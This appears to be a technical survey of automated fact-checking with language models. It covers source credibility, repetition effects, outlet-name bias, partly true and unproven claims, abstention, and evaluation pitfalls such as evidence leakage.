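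Asking a model which source is more credible does not reliably predict its behaviour. Schuster and colleagues compared models' answers to direct questions with their choices in 195 combinations of model and source pair. In 139 of them, the model's stated preference was significant and in the same direction as its choices, but stronger. In 38, the stated preference was the reverse of its choices. A designer who wants to know how a system weighs sources should therefore test it on conflicting articles.

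### Repetition can outweigh the source

Schuster and colleagues then gave the weaker source a numerical advantage. A government agency provided one version of a fact, and social media accounts provided the other in three arrangements. The table shows how far, on average, each arrangement moved the models towards the social media version.

| How the social media version appears | Average shift, in percentage points |
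|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 |
| One account, with the same table printed twice | 30.0 |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 6.2 |

In the first two arrangements, every model switched to favouring the social media version. The models were responding mainly to repeated text. Printing the same account's table twice had almost as much effect as adding a second account, while naming two accounts above one table had little effect, even though it added a source.

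When several outlets reprint one story, the repeated wording in the search results could move the model towards that story before anyone calculates a verdict. Removing exact duplicates would leave reworded copies, which the experiment did not test.

Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore retrained Gemma 3, a model with 4 billion parameters, using an untouched copy of the same model as its teacher. The teacher saw each pair of tables once. The student saw the pair both with and without a repeated table, and the training penalised any difference between its answers and the teacher's:

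loss = 0.2 × (difference without repetition) + 0.8 × (difference with repetition)

The training examples used newspapers and private individuals as sources, and the test used governments and social media accounts. Retraining the model and adding a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, when a government source was compared with no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. In the comparison with social media accounts, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. These results are promising, but so far the method has worked on one small model with short tables, and news articles repeat one another less exactly.

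The models also rarely abstained in another version of the test, which let them answer "Can't be answered". Without source names, that was the only justified answer, since the prompt contained two equally plausible facts and no reason to prefer either. Seven of the 13 models gave that answer a probability below 5%, with or without the names. Only Qwen 2.5 14B with the names (56%) and Qwen 2.5 32B without them (59%) gave it more than 50%.

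### The outlet's name

When the outlets are real, what a model learned about them in training can also affect its judgment. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* finds that models' preferences for particular sources can completely override the content of a text, and that simple instructions often fail to remove these preferences.

In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested seven vision-language models, which can read images as well as text. They made screenshots of news articles and changed only the outlet's name at the top. They asked each model whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source" and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". One model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gave "yes" a probability of 99.8% with the New York Times's name, 81% with the Daily Mail's, 34% with The Sun's and 1% with the National Enquirer's.

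The model's ranking of the eight outlets mostly agreed with MBFC's ratings (correlation 0.88), but the margin of error is wide (0.26 to 1.00) because there were so few outlets. The clearest mistake was that the model ranked the Daily Mail above the Daily Mirror, although MBFC gives the Mail a low rating and the Mirror a higher one.

Liao and Cao compared the influence of the name and the content by writing two versions of each article with the same facts. One version cited named people and public records, and the other used anonymous sources and sensational language. The name influenced the model's answer about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the sourcing did. On average, a badly sourced article under a respected name had an 83% chance of a "yes", compared with 27% for a well-sourced article under a name with a poor reputation. The name mattered more than the content in five of the seven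 models.

The wording of the question explains part of this. An outlet can be trustworthy even if one of its articles is weak, so someone asked about the *source* might reasonably look at the name. The effect persisted under four other wordings, but its size varied. The model could also judge sourcing. When it was asked whether the article cited specific sources, its answers followed the text and were largely unaffected by the name. A one-sentence instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the name's advantage by 89%, a larger reduction than *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* would suggest.

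A designer who adds a reputation score to a prompt that also shows the outlet's name may therefore count reputation twice. Hiding the name would prevent this, but it would also keep the model from using what it knows about outlets that have no rating. Showing the name also lets a fake site exploit a respected outlet's reputation by copying its logo. In Liao and Cao's tests, the logo alone was enough to change the model's answer.

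### When the source information is wrong

Source information is most useful when a good outlet and a poor one contradict each other, as in the Pogba case. Suppose one outlet is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, they err independently, and true and false claims are equally common. When they disagree, the better outlet is right 86% of the time, but a reader who doesn't know which outlet is better can only guess.

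By the same calculation, if the background texts present the poorer outlet as the better one, a model that follows them will be wrong 86% of the time. If this happens in one pair out of five, following them gives the right answer 71% of the time.

Ge and colleagues found such a case in their error analysis, where a model was asked whether Britain's budget deficit had come down under the Conservatives. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact had data showing that it had, while the website Tax Research UK suggested it had not. A machine-written background described Tax Research UK as highly reliable, and the model gave the wrong answer.

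Such errors are likely with obscure outlets, because a model may guess when it lacks information. In examples from Eldifrawi and colleagues, Llama rated one site's credibility as medium because it mistook the site for a local newspaper. It rated the credibility of the Bluegrass Institute, a think tank that MBFC considers highly credible, as low because of its ideology. A fluent paragraph containing such a guess could do more harm than a blank entry, because the fact-checking model would have no sign that information is missing.

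Correct source information can also mislead. In the example above, the more reliable outlet is still wrong in 14% of disagreements, and a model that always follows it will make every one of those mistakes. To avoid them, the model has to detect when the less reliable outlet has better evidence, such as a document or a named witness. The tests with outlet names suggest that models can recognise good sourcing but often give it too little weight when the outlet's name favours the other side. Instructing the model to ignore the outlet would fix this, but it would also discard a signal that is right in 86% of disagreements.

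### What assistants with web search cite

Most people who check a claim with a language model use a general chat assistant, which chooses its own sources. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested four assistants on 100 claims in the second half of 2025. The researchers asked about each claim in six ways, three as a fact-checker and three as someone who already believed it. They rated the cited sites mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC).

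| Assistant | Sources per conversation | Credible sources | Low-credibility sources | Conversations citing disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 6 | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |

Because GPT-5 cited about 20 sources at a time, a rate of 2% meant that it cited a disinformation site in roughly one conversation in seven. A citation is not always an endorsement, since the assistant may have cited a false story to reject it. Qwen Chat's failures were rarer but more serious. When it cited any low-credibility sources, they supported about 60% of the factual statements in its answer.

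The war in Ukraine was one of the hardest topics. The assistants cited about 130 disinformation sources on it, roughly three-quarters of which had ties to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda. The user's apparent belief mattered less than the topic. GPT-4o's share of low-credibility sources rose from 1.8% when the user appeared to be a fact-checker to 2.7% when the user appeared to be a believer, and the other assistants' shares changed very little.

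When GPT-5 switched to a slower "thinking" mode, 85.8% of its sources were credible, compared with 69.8% in its other conversations. The system itself chose when to switch, and did so in only 58 of 600 conversations, so the difference may partly reflect the questions. The test also favoured all the assistants, because fact-checkers had already dealt with every claim. In about 89% of their conversations, GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited at least one fact-checking site, which would not be possible for a new rumour.

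Newer models still differ in what they retrieve. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared them using real questions from chatbot users. For factual questions, 77.0% of the rated sites that GPT-5.4 retrieved were highly credible, compared with 67.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4 also drew on fewer sites, 802 compared with roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for the others.

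Better sources did not always make answers more accurate. Ceron and colleagues used an automated checker to score the factual accuracy of the answers from 0 to 1. With web search turned on, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.890 to 0.896 and Claude's fell from 0.878 to 0.852. Only Gemini improved significantly, from 0.867 to 0.916.

Language models may choose more reputable sources than people do. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compares notes that language models and human volunteers wrote to correct posts on X. The models cited sites with higher MBFC ratings on average. But MBFC covered only 58% of the models' links and 38% of the volunteers', so the comparison leaves out most of the volunteers' links, which may include official documents and specialist sites as well as unreliable sites.

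A citation to a reputable source is useful only if the source supports the answer. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries examined more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, in 31% of the answers, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. ASIS International puts the figure at 72% for Gemini and below 25% for each of the others. When an assistant attributes a false statement to a respected broadcaster, a reader who judges the answer by its sources will trust the statement because of the broadcaster's reputation.

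## Claims that are partly true or unproven

Some claims combine a true part with one that is false, exaggerated or misleading. Others are unproven because the available evidence doesn't settle them. An automatic checker can give either kind a score near zero or mistake it for another kind of claim.

### Three claims that score zero

Suppose a system checks three claims, and every outlet it finds has a reputation of 0.8. The reputation-weighted sum gives all three claims the same score:

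| What the search finds | Score | Side weight |
|---|---|---|
| Two outlets support the claim and two deny it | 0 | 3.2 |
| Four outlets report it without taking a side | 0 | 0 |
| No articles | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds a second number:

side weight = sum of the reputations of all outlets whose articles support or deny the claim

A score of 0 with a side weight of 3.2 means that reputable outlets have taken opposing positions that cancel out, whereas a side weight of 0 means that no outlet has taken a position.

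The side weight doesn't distinguish four neutral articles from an empty search. Four good outlets that stay neutral may have looked for proof and not found it, while an empty search may only mean that the claim is an hour old or the query was poor. Adding up the reputations behind neutral articles would distinguish them (3.2 versus 0). But eight outlets with a reputation of 0.4, split evenly, also have a side weight of 3.2, so a disagreement among poor outlets can look like one among good outlets.

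Log-odds weighting doesn't solve the problem, because it gives all three claims the same chance of being true. That chance is 50% if true and false claims are equally common, and 26.3% if only 26.3% of claims are true, as in the Snopes set. At 26.3%, a system that must answer "true" or "false" would call all three false, including the one for which it found no articles.

Neither the score nor the side weight shows whether the outlets are writing about the same thing. If two outlets confirm one half of a claim and two others deny the other half, the score is 0 and the side weight is 3.2, the same as when the outlets actually disagree.

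### Four situations that need different verdicts

**A compound claim with one false part.** Zhang and colleagues, whose system CoVer adds up scores from a language model, give the example of a post saying that a new study links COVID-19 vaccines to a rise in excess deaths. Evidence may confirm that deaths rose but refute the claim that vaccines caused the rise. An article that confirms only the rise is easily mistaken for support for the whole post. Zhang and colleagues found that CoVer repeatedly made this kind of error, treating evidence that an event had happened as proof of the cause or motive the claim gave for it.

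*Trification* (Barik, Shou and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar failure. In its example, a claim lists several court cases against Donald Trump, places them during his presidency, and adds a loss of $420,000 and fines of more than $500 million. A system that checked the claim one search at a time corroborated some parts but not others. It called the claim "partially substantiated" but gave the verdict "supports".

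Nguyen and colleagues tested their fact-checking website on five claims, one of which was that the police officer leading the Charlie Hebdo investigation had committed suicide. Emergent's journalists ruled this claim false because it exaggerated what had happened, but no article denied it. A claim's score can't fall below zero if no article denies it and no reputation is negative. Better stance detection wouldn't help, because there was no denial to detect. One participant complained of having been completely sure that a claim was true, even after following the links, and then being told it was false. Nguyen and colleagues think the participant meant this claim.

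To catch an exaggeration, a system has to compare the details of the claim with those in the articles. CoVer scores how well names, dates and figures match, but a poor match only reduces an article's weight. A supporting article that scores 0 for the match and 0.9 on the other three measures still adds 0.675 to the supporting side. CoVer is more likely to reject an exaggerated claim in its final check of whether the supporting passages establish the claim.

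In a **real dispute**, reputable sources disagree about the same fact, and the likely error is picking the side with slightly more weight. Not every apparent dispute is real. Zhang and colleagues collected posts on X for which volunteers had written opposing notes, some calling the post misleading and others defending it. In 33% of the cases that two researchers examined by hand, the defenders were arguing that the post needed no note, for example because it was satire or opinion. In other cases, the two sides had different periods or definitions in mind. For instance, a statement can be correct about a government's past policy but wrong about its current one.

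A system can label a claim false merely because it lacks evidence. CoVer does this by design, returning "refuted" if its language model finds the evidence insufficient. A system can also treat repetition as proof, as the simple sum does when it counts copies of one report separately.

### The IBM job cuts

Nguyen and colleagues' joint model found nine outlets covering the claim that IBM would cut more than 110,000 jobs in a week. It rated the claim unlikely to be true because the credible outlets disagreed with it.

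Lowering the probability of "true" was reasonable, since the claim had less support than one that all nine outlets backed. But a claim can be unlikely to be true without being probably false, because the model has a third verdict, "unknown", which can take up some of the probability. In an invented example, the model gives "true" 20%, "unknown" 45% and "false" 35%, so the best single answer is "unknown". If the designer removes that option and rescales the other two, "true" gets 36% and "false" gets 64%, and the verdict becomes "false" even though the nine articles haven't changed.

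The claim also contains a number and a deadline. One outlet could confirm that IBM was planning layoffs while another denied that they would reach 110,000, and both could be right. A system that records these articles as one for and one against would report the claim as disputed when it was actually exaggerated. Waiting would also help, because anyone could check a week later whether the cuts had happened.

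### What datasets do with these claims

A system can learn to answer "unproven" only if its training data contains that answer. Emergent includes the label "unknown", while the Snopes dataset has only "true" and "false". Snopes itself also uses the ratings "mixture", for claims with substantial true and false parts, and "unproven". Popat and colleagues dropped partly true claims, including those rated "mixture", and presumably also dropped "unproven" claims, since these fit neither remaining label.

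Reducing verdicts to two labels is common. *MultiFC* (2019) lists several earlier collections that do this, including one with 23,921 claims from PolitiFact and a site about celebrity gossip. Another collection of 12,836 PolitiFact claims keeps six labels.

CONFACT, the collection of claims on which web pages disagree, also has only two labels, so it tests whether a system can pick the right side of a disagreement that fact-checkers have already resolved. A system earns no credit for recognising that a dispute is still open.

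Zhang and colleagues' collection of posts from X has the same limitation. They count a post as refuted if at least one note calls it misleading and other users rated that note helpful. The most common reason for calling a post misleading was missing context (22,615 instances), ahead of factual error (20,918). Some posts labelled "refuted" may therefore contain no false statement. A system trained on these labels learns to treat a misleading selection of facts the same way as an invented fact.

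### Four labels instead of two

AVeriTeC, a collection of 5,783 claims from fact-checking websites, has four labels: "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, the 2026 comparison of systems across datasets, gives F1 scores for each label. AIC CTU won a 2025 competition on AVeriTeC, and SANCTUARY came second.

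| System | Sees evidence? | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANCTUARY | Yes | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| AIC CTU | Yes | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with a search program | Yes | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0 |
| DistilRoBERTa, a small trained model | No | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | No | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
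| Random guessing | No | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The systems are useful on supported and refuted claims but barely better than guessing on the rest. The programs that scored highest on "conflicting" and on "not enough evidence" saw only the wording of the claim, so they can't have learned to recognise a conflict between sources.

Nearly 60% of the training claims are refuted, and the systems predicted that label even more often than it occurs. Several never predicted "conflicting". Overall accuracy barely reflects this failure because rare labels contribute little to it. SANCTUARY was right on 70.9% of the claims, but its macro-F1, which weights every label equally, was only 48.2 out of 100.

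Part of the difficulty is that the label covers both conflicting evidence and cherry-picking. Evidence conflicts when sources contradict one another. A cherry-picked claim relies on selected facts, and the sources may agree completely about what it leaves out. In one example from the comparison, a claim that a company lobbied against a safety regulation was labelled "conflicting". The evidence attached to it showed only one side, so a system that counts stances can't find a conflict.

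Results can look much better on a simplified version of AVeriTeC. Zhang and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 92.6 for CoVer, but they list only two labels for the dataset, "supported" and "refuted", and in their main tests they give the system the evidence. Leaving out the hard labels and the search for evidence may explain most of the gap between 92.6 and 48.2.

### When the evidence is poor

A stronger language model doesn't remove the problem. The 2026 comparison also tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 AVeriTeC claims, using the same prompt with different evidence:

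| Evidence in the prompt | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.0 |
| Passages from a simple search program | 38.1% | 36.6 |
| Passages from a second search when the model asked for one | 47.6% | 43.2 |
| Evidence that people had selected | 87.3% | 71.2 |

The model did far worse with poor evidence than with none. Without evidence, it was probably relying on its training data, which may have included the original fact-checks. Even with the selected evidence, its macro-F1 was well below its accuracy, so it still did worse on the rarer labels than on the common ones.

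Some of the fall to 38.1% may come from poor search results rather than bad judgments. AVeriTeC's labels depend on the evidence that fact-checkers had. If a system's search returns three irrelevant passages, "not enough evidence" is a sensible answer even to a claim that the fact-checkers could refute, but it is scored as wrong. A system that searches better could settle the same claim, so a verdict of "unproven" should come with a list of what the system searched.

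Some labels are also doubtful. For the comparison, two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, independently examined 40 errors sampled from AVeriTeC and three other collections. Both attributed 38% of the errors to wrong or debatable labels rather than a clear mistake by the system. On AVeriTeC, the debatable cases clustered on the border between "conflicting" and "refuted", where a claim is wrong but has some evidence in its favour. The two models agreed on only 72% of the errors, and no person checked their work. The sample is also so small that the real share could easily be a quarter or a half. Still, the finding is a good reason not to read much into a difference of a few points between two systems.

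### Claims that time will settle

Many unproven claims don't stay that way. On the first day a rumour may have only articles that repeat it, and the denials come later. Popat and colleagues used this pattern in the trend model that they tested on 439 dated claims. For each day, the model calculates how strong the support has been so far:

support strength = average over supporting articles of (probability that the article supports the claim × reputation of its outlet)

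It calculates the strength of denial in the same way. It then fits a straight line through the daily values of each, and uses the slopes of the lines to adjust the result:

trend score = support strength × (1 + slope of support) − denial strength × (1 + slope of denial)

In this invented example, support weakens slightly while denial gains ground:

| Day | Support strength | Denial strength |
|---|---|---|
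| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

By day 4 the two sides are equal, and subtracting one from the other would give zero. The slopes are −0.02 and +0.08 per day, so the trend score is 0.34 × 0.98 − 0.34 × 1.08, or about −0.03, which leans towards "false". The adjustment is small, so the trend matters mainly when the two sides are close.

Because the strengths are averages, twenty copies of an article count no more than one. This protects the model against mass reprinting, but it also lets one confident denial from a good outlet outweigh twenty independent reports from slightly weaker ones.

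The best version weighted the trend score at 0.6 and the probability from the articles' language, stance and sources at 0.4. It reached about 80% macro-averaged accuracy within four or five days. Every method except counting caught up within the month, so the benefit of the trend was an earlier answer. Only 54 of the 439 claims were true, so the accuracy figure has a margin of error of about six points either way.

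This experiment doesn't show how to handle a claim while it is unproven. Snopes eventually rated all 439 claims true or false, so the test included no claims that were never settled. A verdict on day 2 counted as correct if it matched the later rating, even if it was a lucky guess, and "too early to say" was not an available answer.

A correct verdict can also become wrong over time. Zhang and colleagues found that CoVer sometimes relied on evidence that later events had made outdated, or failed to keep to the period the claim was about. A system can limit these errors by dating each verdict and searching again after a few days, particularly if most of the articles from the first search were neutral.

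### Splitting a claim into parts

Splitting helps most with compound claims. Suppose a post says that vaccines caused a rise in deaths. Two outlets with a reputation of 0.8 confirm that deaths rose, and two others with the same reputation deny that vaccines were the cause. If the system scores the post as one claim, it gets 0 and looks disputed. Scoring the parts separately gives "deaths rose" +1.6 and "vaccines caused the rise" −1.6, so the system can show the reader which part is true and which is false.

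A system that checks each part of a claim separately must then rate the whole claim. Averaging the results treats all parts as equally important. If a post correctly says that a study exists, that it is new and that deaths rose, but wrongly says that vaccines were the cause, an average would rate it 75% true even though its main point is false. Calling a claim false whenever any part is false is too strict, because one wrong date would make an otherwise accurate report count as false.

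Splitting a claim into parts also creates more chances to make a mistake. If a system judges each part correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all four parts of a four-part claim right only about 66% of the time.

Experiments give splitting a mixed record. CoVer itself weighs evidence for the claim as a whole, but Zhang and colleagues compared it with ClaimDecomp, a method that separates a claim into its stated and implied parts, checks each one and combines the results. Both methods received the same evidence. The figures are macro-F1:

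| Test | ClaimDecomp (splits the claim) | CoVer (does not) |
|---|---|---|
| CONFACT, 287 claims confirmed by people | 67.3 | 77.1 |
| CONFACT, all 611 claims | 76.2 | 83.1 |
| Disputed posts on X | 54.3 | 68.0 |

The methods differ in other ways besides splitting, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting. All three tests also accept only "supported" or "refuted", so a method that correctly found a claim half true would get no credit. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how well splitting helps identify partly true claims, which is its most useful purpose.

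How a system connects the parts seems to matter a great deal. Barik and colleagues' system plans all its checks before it starts and arranges them in a graph that shows which checks depend on others. It uses four kinds of step:

- A search step looks for evidence on one part of the claim.
- A refining step replaces vague references. In the claim about Trump, it would replace "these actions" with the names of the court cases.
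- A reasoning step draws an interim conclusion from several earlier results.
- A judging step gives the verdict.

The system had an average macro-F1 of 70.6 on four sets of complex claims drawn from Wikipedia, compared with 68.4 for the best earlier method. The average fell to 66.3 without the refining steps, and to 61.6 without the reasoning steps as well. A system that only cuts a claim into pieces and checks them separately would therefore lose much of the benefit. Missing evidence remained a problem. When the system checked whether a man named Arthur Noss had been a gunner in the Battle of Britain and the Battle of Malta, it found evidence that he had been a gunner but none about the battles. It could only answer "supports" or "refutes", and it chose the wrong one.

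Zhang and colleagues ran a small test with a third verdict, "partially supported". CoVer was right 80.6% of the time and had a macro-F1 of 68.0, just ahead of the best competing method at 66.5. This is encouraging, but the third verdict groups partly true claims with partly unproven ones, because its definition includes claims with one confirmed part and one part that merely lacks support.

### Deciding when to abstain

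A system can also *abstain*, which means answering that the evidence doesn't suffice. The right threshold depends on how harmful a mistake is. If an abstention counts as zero, and a wrong verdict does C times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should give a verdict only when

probability that the verdict is right > C ÷ (C + 1)

If a mistake is four times as bad as a correct answer is good, the system should give a verdict only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. In the earlier example with five outlets, log-odds weighting gave the claim a 9% chance of being true, so the verdict "false" had a 91% chance of being right and would meet the threshold. Allowing for a program that misreads 30% of stances raised the claim's chance of being true to 34%. "False" would then have only a 66% chance of being right, and the system should abstain. If the system's probabilities are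 overconfident, it will abstain too rarely.

Caution has a price. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, tested five older language models on claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73.3%, but declined to classify 43% of the claims. Llama 3.1 8B declined only 10.4% and was 62.7% accurate. If those accuracies cover only the claims that each model classified, 100 claims would turn out like this:

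| Model | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 15 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 33 | 10 |

GPT-4o makes fewer than half as many mistakes as Llama, but Llama gives 14 more correct verdicts. By the measure above, GPT-4o is the better choice if a mistake does at least about 0.8 times as much harm as a correct verdict does good. Mistakes probably do that much harm for a public fact-checker. But declining is useful only if the model declines the right claims, and a high refusal rate doesn't show that it does.

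A system that can't abstain needs a default verdict for ties. When Zhang and colleagues changed CoVer's default from "refuted" to "supported", results improved by 4.19 percentage points on the smaller CONFACT set and fell by 2.15 points on a test of choosing between notes on X. Neither default is right in general, because a tie is not evidence for either side.

A system can use the side weight to explain why it is abstaining. Dividing the score by the side weight gives a balance between −1 (all denial) and +1 (all support). Suppose the system answers "not enough evidence" when the side weight is below 1.5. Otherwise, it answers "disputed" when the balance is between −0.5 and +0.5, "true" when it is higher, and "false" when it is lower. A designer would have to tune these invented thresholds on real claims.

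| Articles found | Score | Side weight | Balance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two outlets rated 0.8 support the claim, two deny it | 0 | 3.2 | 0 | Disputed |
| Neutral articles only, or none | 0 | 0 | none | Not enough evidence |
| The three articles about Robert Plant's contract | −0.4 | 1.2 | −0.33 | Not enough evidence |
| Two outlets rated 0.8 confirm one half, two deny the other | 0 | 3.2 | 0 | Disputed |
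| Three outlets rated 0.8 support an exaggerated claim | +2.4 | 2.4 | +1 | True |

The rule handles the real dispute and the missing evidence well, but it loses the plain sum's correct verdict that the Plant rumour is false. The compound claim still looks disputed, so the system would have to split it before applying the rule. No threshold helps with the exaggeration, because its balance is already at its maximum.

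### Graded verdicts

Fact-checkers often use grades such as "mostly true". To compare fact-checking organisations, Saju and colleagues converted the organisations' many ratings into five grades: false, mostly false, partly false or misleading, mostly true, and true. PolitiFact's "half true" became "partly false or misleading". These grades suit partly true claims better than two labels do, but an accurate but misleading claim gets the same middle grade as one that is half wrong.

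None of the five grades means "unproven". If a designer cuts the range of scores into five equal bands, a claim with no articles falls in the middle and is graded partly false. This mistakes the probability that a claim is true for the share of it that is true. For example, a 50% chance that IBM will cut 110,000 jobs is different from a certainty that it will cut 55,000.

A better verdict would grade how much of the claim is true separately from how strong the evidence is. For the post about vaccines, the system could answer that deaths rose, that the study doesn't show vaccines to be the cause, and that the evidence on both points is good. For a new rumour, it could leave the truth grade blank. Such verdicts are hard to produce reliably, because each extra label leaves fewer examples of each to learn from, and systems already perform poorly on two of AVeriTeC's four labels.

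## Testing whether such a system works

A fact-checking system can score well on a test but check new claims poorly, for instance because most of the test claims were false or the search results contained the answer. An evaluator has to rule out these explanations before attributing the score to the system's use of stance and reputation.

### Compare it with a program that checks nothing

The choice of measure can decide which of two systems looks better. On the Snopes set, the joint model that Popat and colleagues built beat their simpler system overall but lost to it on macro-averaged accuracy. The table compares both with a program that always answers "false":

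| | Always "false" | Simpler system | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims recognised | 0% | 83.21% | 71.26% |
| False claims recognised | 100% | 80.78% | 88.74% |
| Overall accuracy | 73.7% | 81.39% | 84.02% |
| Macro-averaged accuracy | 50% | 82.00% | 80.00% |

The joint model's training maximises overall accuracy, which favours the more common verdict. A heavier penalty for mistakes on true claims did not fully offset this. On these figures, the joint model is the better choice only if more than about 60% of the claims it will check are false.

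Always answering "false" is an easy baseline to beat, so the comparison should also include older methods. Popat and colleagues ran five truth-discovery methods on the same claims, and the best reached a macro-averaged accuracy of 65.89%.

Running the same system twice also helps. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) sent a language model identical requests about 293 claims twice and got a different verdict on 20 of them. They therefore don't treat a difference of up to four percentage points between two versions of a system as evidence that one is better.

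### Remove the answer from the evidence

A search for an old claim often returns the fact-check that settled it, which leaks the verdict to the system being tested. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, looked for such leaks in MultiFC, a collection of claims from 26 fact-checking organisations with Google results attached. Their program found leaked evidence for 69.7% of 16,244 false or misleading claims. Their hand checks imply the true share is closer to 77%, because the program missed some leaks.

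Blocking fact-checking sites doesn't remove all the leaked evidence. Web addresses alone revealed a leak for only 55.6% of the claims, and the program found the rest by looking for telltale phrases. For a false story about the country singer Merle Haggard's will, the leak was a Pinterest page that mentioned "fake news reports". A small language model trained on the search results was right on 59.3% of PolitiFact claims with leaked evidence and 25.9% of those without it. Glockner and colleagues confirmed the effect by testing the model on the same claims with leaked and unleaked evidence.

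Assistants that search the web can find the answer in the same way. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested models on claims that PolitiFact had already checked. Two GPT models with web search linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 44% to 59% of their answers. When the researchers gave models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, including the verdicts, macro-F1 rose by an average of 233%. This result is good evidence that models can use an existing fact-check, but it doesn't show how they would handle a claim that nobody has checked.

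### Check the dates

Evidence can also reveal the answer by being too recent. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, give the example of the claim that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory. In April 2020 Facebook removed posts making this claim, and in May 2021 it allowed them again. A system tested on the claim today can draw on a debate that a fact-checker in April 2020 could not have read.

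Restricting the search to pages published before the claim is an unreliable remedy, because search engines' date filters let later information through. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested these filters on about 390 forecasting questions with known outcomes. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff. A 2016 article about North Korean missiles, for example, had a "related articles" box that mentioned a launch in December 2023. Other pages had been updated since publication or displayed the wrong date.

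Saved copies of web pages are safer. *AVeriTeC* (2023), which introduced the dataset of that name, describes saving every page used as evidence to the Internet Archive. But the archive's date shows when someone saved a page, which may be long after its publication. Lu and Setiawan therefore looked for publication dates in the pages and their addresses, but found usable dates for only about 40% of the pieces of evidence.

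They then removed fact-checking sites from the evidence and gave a language model either all that remained or only what they could date to before the claim. Using all the remaining evidence raised accuracy by 6.3 points on AVeriTeC's true and false claims, but made almost no difference on QuanTemp++, a collection of claims about numbers. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025), which presents QuanTemp++, describes blocking more than 150 fact-checking sites and using a search engine's date filter. Few of the remaining pages are dated later than the claim, though a page with an early date may contain later updates.

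### Test for memorised outcomes and familiar outlets

Removing late evidence doesn't help if a language model learned the outcome in training. Lu and Setiawan tested for this by giving Qwen3-14B claims without evidence, first as written and then with placeholders for names and dates. Accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, but the share of true claims that the model labelled true fell from 42.1% to 13.1%. For example, the model rated the claim that Kanye West was running for president in 2020 as certainly true, but rated it as certainly false after the names were replaced.

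Claims without names are harder to judge, which could explain some of the fall. But GPT-2 XL, an older and much weaker model whose training text predates almost all of these claims, recognised more true claims once the names were removed. Testing on claims newer than the model's training data avoids the problem.

A system may also recognise outlets from its training data. In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) trained a model to label articles as reliable or unreliable, using each outlet's rating as the correct label for its articles. Because the model had partly learned to recognise outlets, its accuracy fell from 96.9% when the same outlets appeared in training and testing to an average of 80.4% on new outlets. Accuracy on new outlets varied widely depending on which ones were held back.

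A system that uses source reputation can legitimately recognise outlets, since a public tool will repeatedly process articles from outlets such as the New York Times. But evaluators should test it on outlets it has never rated too, because a new claim may first appear on one of them. Zhou and colleagues also recommend separating training and test articles by date, since many outlets cover the same story within a few days.

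### When nobody has denied the claim yet

Glockner and colleagues also argue that leaks hide a deeper problem, which is that nobody may have contradicted a new false claim yet. Their example is the claim that producing COVID-19 vaccines might kill 500,000 sharks. No newspaper would have reported beforehand that vaccine production would not kill sharks. Fact-checkers rejected the claim by tracing it to the false assumption that these vaccines used squalene, an oil harvested from sharks. Later searches would then find the fact-checkers' article denying the claim.

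To see how common this is, Glockner and colleagues studied how PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 75 false or mostly false claims:

| Main reason for rejecting the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Evidence contradicted the claim directly | 20 |
| The reasoning or material behind the claim was wrong | 35 |
| The claim came from a source that was not credible, such as a satirical site | 14 |
| No trusted evidence supported the claim | 5 |
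| Other | 1 |

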